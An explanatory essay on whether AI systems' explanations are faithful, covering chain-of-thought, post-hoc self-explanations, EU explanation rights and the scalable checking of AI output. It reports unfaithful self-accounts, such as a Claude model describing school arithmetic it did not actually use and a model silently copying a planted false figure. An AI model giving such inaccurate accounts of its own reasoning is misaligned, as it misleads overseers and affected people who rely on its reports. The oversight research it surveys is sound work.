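# Explanations demanded of advanced AI systems, and how to tell faithful ones from persuasive ones

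## What an AI system's explanation is

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account, meant for a person, of why the system produced a particular answer or decision. Patients, loan applicants, engineers and regulators all ask for such accounts, and researchers in explainable AI have tried for decades to supply them. The task was easier for older systems such as MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections. MYCIN applied rules that people had written, so it could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has no such list. Most of the trouble with explanations arises because the model can still produce fluent text about its reasons without one.

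### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in all the text so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, and outputs one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, reports that a model performs billions of computations for every word.

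No programmer wrote the procedure that these computations follow. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, run huge amounts of text through it, and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its predictions of the next token. Most chat models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the language model again so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, a process that favours whatever people tend to rate highly.

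Anyone who has a model's files can print every number in it, but the printout would not be a list of reasons. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) pointed to hundreds of billions of connections, some of them used many times for a single piece of text, and concluded that a precise account would be too complex for any human to understand. Neurons, the small units that make up these networks, also do not correspond to single ideas, since each usually performs several unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trace this to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, so that concepts cannot each have their own neuron. A researcher looking for the neuron that means "this patient is elderly" will probably not find one. The 2023 paper also reported that no technique could then satisfactorily lay out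 the knowledge or reasoning behind an output. Researchers have since built tools that partly do this for some outputs.

### Two patients

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' descriptions differ only in age, and the model gives them opposite answers. Age therefore made the difference, provided the model answers consistently when it gets the same description twice.

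A typical description in the dataset behind the example is short: a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not angina, a flat ST segment (a feature of the heart trace), no angina on exercise, and normal blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and resting ECG. Suppose a doctor asks why the model flagged one of the two patients, and the reply cites only the chest pain and the ST segment. Those findings may well have contributed, but the other patient had them too and got the opposite answer, so the reply doesn't explain why the model treated the two patients differently.

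### What the doctor might get to read

The doctor's "why?" can bring back several quite different things, and products do not always make clear which one is on the screen.

One kind of explanation is the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is missing, finds it with Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13), and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. Writing these steps can help the model reach the answer, because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. Having written "13", for example, helps it reach "30". Models often do better on hard problems when they write such text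 first.

The same opaque computation produces both the answer and the reasoning text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the written steps are the ones that mattered. If a false line in the question states that the three sides add up to 32, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Many researchers still treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and classed 217 of them as basing a method or a safety claim on the text being a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts, but they show that the practice is not rare.

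Most users of commercial products never see the chain of thought. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that the company never returns the raw text. Developers can get only a summary written by a different model, and for the newer Claude models they must switch the summary on. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from the period of GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give their raw reasoning to whoever runs them, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to show end users a summary instead, because the raw text may contain harmful content or private instructions.

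So the doctor may be reading one model's summary of another model's text, and age can be left out at either step. Summaries can also contain little information. In OpenAI's own sample, where the question is about the capital of France, the summary describes the answer as a well-known fact and is mostly about whether to add a hint of the city's charm.

The doctor can also ask the model to explain its answer after giving it. The reply is called a post-hoc self-explanation because it follows the answer and the same model writes it. The model generates it token by token, like any other reply. Anthropic found an inaccurate one when its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model ran two computations side by side, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other fixing its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described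 the method taught in school, carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to *explain* arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to *do* arithmetic by itself. Because the answer was right and the explanation was sensible, the mismatch showed up only when the researchers examined the model's internal computation. This is one small model on a trivial task, and it doesn't follow that self-explanations are worthless.

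Feature attribution is also post-hoc, but a separate tool produces it, and instead of prose it gives each input a score for how much that input moved the answer. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two best-known methods. One of them, LIME, approximates the model's behaviour around one case with a much simpler model that a person can read. For the patient, the tool would vary the description in many small ways, record the answers, and fit something like a weighted sum to them, with the weights serving as the explanation.

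SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each input. The score averages what the input adds over all the combinations of other inputs that could already be present. In an invented example with two inputs, age and chest pain, a model estimates the chance of heart disease at 20% with both hidden, 50% with age alone, 30% with chest pain alone and 70% with both. Age adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is (30 + 40) / 2 = 35. Chest pain adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. The scores sum to 50, the difference between 20% and 70%.

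Scores of this kind would have shown the doctor that age counted, but not why. They also obscure how inputs work together. Chest pain counted twice as much once age was known, and the single figure of 15 does not show this. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, a link that no single word's score can express.

The last kind of explanation is a researcher's description of a model's internal components. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global or mechanistic ones, which are meant to describe how the whole model works. The tracing work on Claude falls between the two because it examines the model's internal mechanisms, but only for one question at a time. Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million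 components, called features, that match recognisable concepts more often than the original model's components do. They then mapped which features fed into which to produce an output.

In one of their cases, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and the model had to name the one further symptom most worth asking about. Its top suggestion was visual disturbances. The map showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, contributing to that suggestion, although the word does not appear in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features in the real model, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

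That is far better evidence about causes than any text the model could have written, because it came from intervening on the computation itself. But the method is slow, and Anthropic estimated that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw a small fraction of the mechanism. Doctors don't get this kind of evidence with a model's diagnosis, and the researchers warned against using it to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

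### Correct, plausible, faithful

Whichever of these the doctor reads, three questions are open, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Whether the answer is correct depends on the state of the patient's heart, not on the explanation. Further tests or time will settle it.

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to the person reading it. The reply would seem reasonable to a cardiologist, who would expect it to mention chest pain and an abnormal heart trace.

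An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what led the system to its answer, though researchers disagree about how to make that definition exact. The reply does badly by this standard because it leaves out the patient's age. A blunter reply, that the model gave age decisive weight, might seem crude to the same cardiologist and still be more accurate.

Any of these can come without the others. If the patient really has heart disease, the doctor has a correct answer and a plausible explanation, but a false picture of the system. That may not matter for this patient, since age is a genuine risk factor and a model isn't wrong to take it into account. But the doctor will use the system again, and she can't judge whether it relies too heavily on age if she doesn't know that it uses age at all. If the system relied instead on something that ought to be irrelevant, such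 as the patient's insurer, the same omission would hide a serious defect. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, and someone trying to find the mistake in a wrong diagnosis needs a faithful account of how the system reached it.

Persuasiveness, which people often confuse with plausibility, is how far an explanation raises acceptance of an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers what they think of the explanation, but to measure persuasiveness they have to compare how many people accept the answer with and without it. An explanation can be plausible without being persuasive. For example, a doctor may find an explanation entirely reasonable but reject the diagnosis because the explanation relies on a test result she knows is out of date. The explanation is still useful to her. Sun worries instead that a readable,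 persuasive explanation can give users unfounded confidence when it does not match the model's decision process.

### Who asks, and what they need

A person affected by a decision usually wants to know whether to contest it and what would have changed it. The patient needs to know whether her age or her blood pressure decided the outcome, because she can only change her blood pressure. If she is given a plausible explanation that names the wrong factor, she will try to fix the wrong thing.

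The doctor is a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. Sun describes fact-checkers in the same position, who care how a verdict was reached because they must decide whether and how far to rely on it. Such users most need to know whether the answer is right, and a faithful explanation may help them only indirectly. An explanation that points to a finding the doctor can check herself might help her more than a complete account of what caused the answer.

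An explanation is of little use to developers looking for faults unless it is faithful. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the system writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who read that reasoning would look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault is in the classification, so the explanation leaves them worse off than having none.

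Regulators and courts may take up a single case, but a regulator often has to know about a pattern, such as whether a system treats old and young patients differently across thousands of decisions, and whether anyone at the company would notice. Individual explanations are weak evidence of such a pattern because each can be plausible but omit a factor common to all the decisions. A regulator with access to the system can instead run pairs of patient records through it that differ only in age, and count how often the answer changes.

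## What the law and the public ask AI systems to explain

Lawmakers make two demands of AI companies, which public debate often treats as one under the word "transparency". The first is for information about a system as a whole, such as documents, test results and access for auditors. Laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models mostly make this demand. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model's documentation, fine the provider for misleading answers, and evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary (current text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The second demand is for an explanation of a single decision, which a person would need to learn why a bank turned her down.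 Two provisions of European law now grant such an explanation.

### A ten-euro phone contract

In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) to refuse a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

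D&B told CK very little. It gave her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in it. The score showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on a profile that rated her unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that D&B had broken the GDPR. D&B still supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what D&B had to tell her.

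The GDPR's rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing" can apply to a credit agency even when it only supplies a score and the phone company decides. The CJEU established this in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. In his opinion advising the judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) summarised the rule as treating the production of a score as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

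### What D&B had to explain

Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it in the title of a well-known 2017 article. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the matter by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not be enough.

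Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not meet the requirement either. The judges reasoned that the right exists to let people state their view of a decision and contest it, and hardly anyone could do that with a page of mathematics or an account of every step. But they also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

The judgment is based on the assumption that somebody knows the procedure and only has to explain it simply. This is a problem for a company if its decisions come from a large language model. The Vienna court's expert could ask for D&B's formula because a credit score of this kind has one, but nobody could supply the equivalent for a language model, let alone shorten it for a customer.

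The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, without describing the procedure. Anyone with access to the system can check such a statement by altering the data and running the system again. Researchers use the same idea to test explanations.

But a company can choose which change to mention. In an invented example, a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 52: 30 for her payment history, 20 for her income and 2 for the district she lives in. A pay rise worth 8 more points would have got her the loan, and so would a move to a district worth 10. Both statements are true, but the lender will probably prefer to mention the pay rise, while an applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the district.

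The judgment gives her some protection, because the explanation must let her understand which of her data went into the decision. It is less clear whether she may also learn how much each item counted. Richard de la Tour thought that the explanation should include the weighting of the criteria. The judges did not say so explicitly, although the CJEU's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to both which data were used and how. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer lawyers, concluded that consumers still have no direct right to know the weights.

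### Could CK check what D&B told her?

The Vienna court asked whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the recipient can check its accuracy. Otherwise, it reasoned, any company could send false information and the right would be useless.

Its expert had proposed a check in which D&B would give CK the formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. D&B would also give her the details of at least 25 comparable people it had scored by the same rule at around the same time. CK could then put each person's data through the formula and see whether it produced the score D&B had given them. It is much harder for a company to invent a simple formula that fits 25 scores than to invent one that fits a single score.

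Richard de la Tour accepted the principle but did not go that far. He thought the information had to be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy and to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he thought D&B need not disclose an algorithm that a layperson could not understand, and he saw no general duty to hand over other people's data, though anonymised examples might help.

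The CJEU cited his opinion on several other points but left this one out of its ruling. In three paragraphs on accuracy, it said that people can check that their personal data are correct, but under a different part of Article 15. CK can demand the profile that D&B made for the phone company if D&B never sent it to her. If that profile differed from the score she received, D&B must explain the difference, including how it reached the result that counted against her.

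So D&B must describe what it actually did, but CK has no clear right to the material she would need to check its description. The judges did not expressly reject such a right, and a later case might establish it. For now, most people will be worse placed than CK, who could point to a glaring contradiction. If D&B had sent her a low score with a sensible reason, she would have had no cause for suspicion, even if the reason was false. A company that would rather look fair than be accurate therefore has an incentive to give a sensible reason whether or not it is true.

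A regulator or a court could check the explanation for her, and the judgment makes this easier because a company that claims a trade secret can no longer just refuse. It must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority must independently verify the company's explanation, but the ruling requires it only to balance the interests. An authority that sees the real procedure may well compare it with the explanation anyway.

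### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", resembles the right already discussed, but its wording differs at almost every point.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as the CJEU interprets it | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller of the personal data (here D&B) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system and takes the decision |
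| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What to explain | "The procedure and principles actually applied" | What part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and "the main elements of the decision taken" |
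| In what form | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible | "Clear and meaningful" |
| Accuracy | Follows from "actually applied", but with no clear right to the means of checking | No express requirement |

Article 86 covers more decisions in one respect, because it also applies when a human official makes the decision using the system's output. But it requires less explanation of the system itself. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its loan officer considered her credit score among other things, and refused the loan because of the low score and an irregular income. On a literal reading, this explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires, without telling her why the score was low.

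The bank may not know, since it probably bought the system from another company, but the duty to explain falls on the bank alone. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers such as the bank, notes that the supplier is responsible for providing instructions for use that contain what the deployer needs, but does not answer requests from the people affected.

Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate, and it gives the applicant no way to check it. The same law does require accuracy when the Commission requests information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 91, the Commission must warn the provider of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. A court could still hold that a false explanation is not "meaningful", and the CJEU's reading of that word in the GDPR points in this direction.

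The right also covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and it excludes those listed under critical infrastructure. Software that diagnoses heart disease would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so the patient whose age tipped the diagnosis would usually have no claim under Article 86. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

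### Whether the right is in force

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight, among other reasons. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on Annex III systems. This might suggest that the right to an explanation moved with them.

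The postponement apparently did not affect Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to it. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the Act's general starting date stayed at 2 August 2026. On this reading, people have had the Article 86 right since then.

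The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little effect yet. Article 6, which makes Annex III systems legally "high-risk", is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 names Annex III itself and that the legislators chose not to postpone it. Both readings are arguable, and a court will probably have to choose between them. Even if the applicant is right, she might not know there is anything to ask about, because the deployer's duty to tell people that it used a high-risk system is also postponed, as is the supplier's duty to provide instructions.

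### Why demand an explanation at all

The CJEU argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it effectively. A person who does not know why she was refused can complain, but she cannot say what is wrong with the refusal. If D&B had held an old address for CK, she could have corrected it, but she would have had little reason to check unless she knew that her address affected the decision.

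Explanations can also expose faults that the system's owner has missed. A 2015 healthcare paper by Caruana and colleagues describes an example. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Because the researchers could read the rule, they realized that a hospital using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent away people in particular danger.

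Others base the demand for explanations on respect for the person. Institutions that decide who gets loans, jobs or benefits have power over people who mostly can't opt out. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher, argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people in this position need explanations to advocate for their own interests, both when they plan with the rules in mind and when they hold the institution to account. On this view, an applicant deserves reasons even if the decision was correct and no appeal would succeed.

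All of these arguments depend on the explanation being faithful. A false explanation probably undermines the argument from respect most, because it is more insulting to placate someone with an invented reason than to give her none.

### Would reliability be better?

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should give more weight to whether a system works than to whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. Medical theories that seemed to explain why a treatment should work, on the other hand, have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore wanted regulators to require careful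 testing of a system's accuracy for a particular use, and not to make explanation a general requirement.

This seems largely right for the doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis. A persuasive explanation could distract her from a system's poor record with patients like hers.

The pneumonia case shows one limit of London's argument. Testing the model against past hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because those records included the benefit of intensive care. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed it, but only by putting patients at risk, and reading the rule was much easier. London could fairly answer that this is a case for better testing, since the proposed use of the model differed from the practice reflected in the records. But people have to suspect a problem before they can design a test to find it, and a readable rule gives them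 a reason to suspect one.

The other limit is that reliability is measured over many cases, so it can't show whether the one decision a person is contesting was right. If a credit score is right about 95 applicants in 100, a bank has good reason to use it. But the other five still need a way to show that it is wrong about them, and the bank will cite the 95% figure against them when they try.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

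John Zerilli and colleagues raised a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that it is hard to justify demanding far more from machines than we accept from people. When a judge or a loan officer gives reasons, we accept an account in ordinary terms of what they believed and were trying to do, without asking for a description of what happened in their brain. We accept this even though a bias or habit they never noticed may have played a part.

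The best-known evidence about human explanations is in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, none of the 52 shoppers mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all denied it.

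Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices from general ideas about what would be a sensible reason, without observing what caused the choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition, which described carrying the one, looks very similar. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) objected to the stocking study, arguing that position may have influenced shoppers through something they could have reported if asked differently. For example, someone who inspects the pairs from left to right and sees no difference might settle on the last one. The study also involved a trivial choice among identical objects, so there was no good reason to report. It shows that people can be sincerely wrong about why they chose something, but it doesn't measure how often judges are wrong about why they gave a sentence.

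In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defended the double standard. They argued that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. When a driver says she didn't see a cyclist, other people know roughly what happened, because their eyes and attention work much as hers do. The imagined self-driving car that mistook a cyclist for a static sign fails in a way no driver would, and an explanation in everyday terms would probably mislead.

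There are also practical reasons to check machines' explanations. A bank can rerun a scoring system thousands of times with one fact about the applicant changed, which is impossible with a loan officer's past decision. One system may also decide far more cases than any official, so a single fault can affect everyone it scores. Courts already check the reasons people give. They hear appeals, and in discrimination cases they look at statistics as well as a manager's stated motives. Zerilli and colleagues are right that we tolerate poor explanations from people, but the stocking study seems a better reason to check explanations from both people and machines than to be less strict with machines.

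### Do people want the explanations?

Both European rights depend on somebody asking. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises work by Alex Chan, an economist at the school, who tested whether people choose to see an explanation when offered one. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI system had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them when offered one.

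Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid, which gave them the same interest as the lender. They were more eager than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially after learning that an explanation might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap nearly vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. These participants seem to have avoided explanations that might make a profitable choice look discriminatory, rather than explanations in general.

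The 45% figure comes from people making decisions about others. A refused borrower has more reason to ask for an explanation and less to be embarrassed about, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would use a legal right to one. It is more worrying for proposals that rely on the official in charge to read the explanation and catch unfair decisions, because the officials who stand to gain most from a biased rating may be the least inclined to read it.

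Chan's other experiment left out fairness and found a different obstacle. Participants assessed a loan that an AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and stated what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a full-time professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they now had good reason to disregard the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters explicitly took them through the reasoning.

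## How far a person can check an advanced system's answer

A doctor can sometimes establish that an AI system's diagnosis is right without knowing anything about how the system reached it. The checkability of an answer is how far a person can do this, and with how much effort. That effort has to be compared with the effort of producing the answer, because someone who has to redo all the work to check an answer gains little from the system. How much the check establishes also matters. Running a spelling check over a contract takes almost no effort, but a contract that passes can still have ruinous terms.

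### Direct checks and formal proofs

The strongest checks test the answer itself and leave no doubt. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If she divided by each prime in turn, she would fail 22 times before she got to 83. But if a system tells her the answer is 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. She needs no explanation, and a false one would not affect the check.

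Often only one of the possible answers is easy to check. If a system reports two factors of a number, a person can check them by multiplying. If it correctly reports that 8,053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply, and checking by division would mean trying all 24 primes up to 89. Claims that something does not exist are often hard to check for this reason. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by triggering it, but confirming that a program has no bugs means ruling out every possible one.

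Research mathematics mostly produces arguments, which other mathematicians normally check by reading them. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can replace much of that reading. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A sign error or a skipped case makes the check fail. If the proof passes, a reader can be almost certain that the formal statement follows from the axioms without reading the proof.

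A person who uses Lean to check a system's proof still has to read the statement being proved, because Lean cannot establish that it means what its author intended. Fermat's last theorem, for example, says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating it into Lean, a system could refute the translated statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would rightly accept the refutation, but it would not apply to Fermat's theorem. This mistake is easy to spot, but statements in current research can depend on long chains of definitions, and a slip in any of them can change what the theorem means.

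### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many but not all of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

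OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so presumably nobody had checked that argument with it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some of the corrections were to statements and citations, and a proof can pass Lean's check even when those contain mistakes.

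The company says that its own audit found these problems. As far as news reports show, no outside mathematician had confirmed or refuted any of the major results in the first days after the release. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to review a major result. The way the papers are written may slow review further. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it as unintelligible. The manuscripts without a Lean version took hours to produce and may take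 months to check, which is the reverse of the 8,051 example.

Even when every proof passes, a Lean certificate cannot show that a result is new or that it matters. In an earlier release in August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results with a Lean certificate for each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Experts then spent days on the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The theorems could still be true despite the citation problems.

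### Outcomes and samples

Most answers have no proof, so people act on them and see what happens. A programmer runs the code, and a bank waits to see whether the borrower repays. An answer that passes has worked in the cases people tried, which may not be the cases that matter. Tests can also be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in a well-known set of programming tasks, some of the instructions didn't match what the tests measured.

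Sometimes no outcome ever shows whether the answer was right. The phone company that refused CK will not find out whether she would have paid her €10 a month. Similarly, a lender hardly ever learns which applicants it was wrong to refuse, though it does learn which ones it was wrong to accept, because they default.

Reading only part of an answer also saves effort, but it works badly for a long argument. If one of 300 steps is wrong and a reader checks 20 at random, she has a 6.7% chance of picking the wrong one. She would have to read 285 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 30 of the steps were wrong, a random 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at revealing that a system makes many mistakes, and useful for estimating the overall error rate across many separate answers. It gives little assurance about a chain of reasoning that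 a single mistake can break, as the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts did. These odds also assume that the reader recognises a wrong step when she sees it.

### How much people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of what happens when AI tools produce work faster than people can read it. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

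By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It labelled about 90% of those pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Both before and after, a reviewer just clicked to approve about half of all pull requests. AI review tools took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

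Nothing obviously broke, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But this measure covers only outcomes over a short period and misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, so He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, an extreme case because it was keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it.

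Reviewers short of time tend to rely on signs of care, such as clear writing. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers can no longer rely on clear writing, because AI tools now produce competent prose for good and bad research alike. A single author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

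### Checking with the help of another AI

If people can't read everything, another AI system can read it for them. Its report may also need checking, but this can be much easier than checking the original answer. If an AI reviewer reports that step 212 of a proof has the wrong sign, a mathematician may be able to confirm it in a minute.

AI reviewers of scientific papers find real problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper far more often than human reviewers did, with an overlap of 20.9% against 3.4%. Three AI reviewers therefore provide less assurance than three independent checks, since they are likely to miss the same things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review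 at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AI conference AAAI-26 tried out AI reviews, 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, but 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate procedure, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments over several rounds. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, then decides which answer is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when an able opponent is looking for its flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single AI adviser argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it is right. In critique, a simpler procedure than debate, one system proposes an answer, another says whether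 it agrees and why, and the judge reads both.

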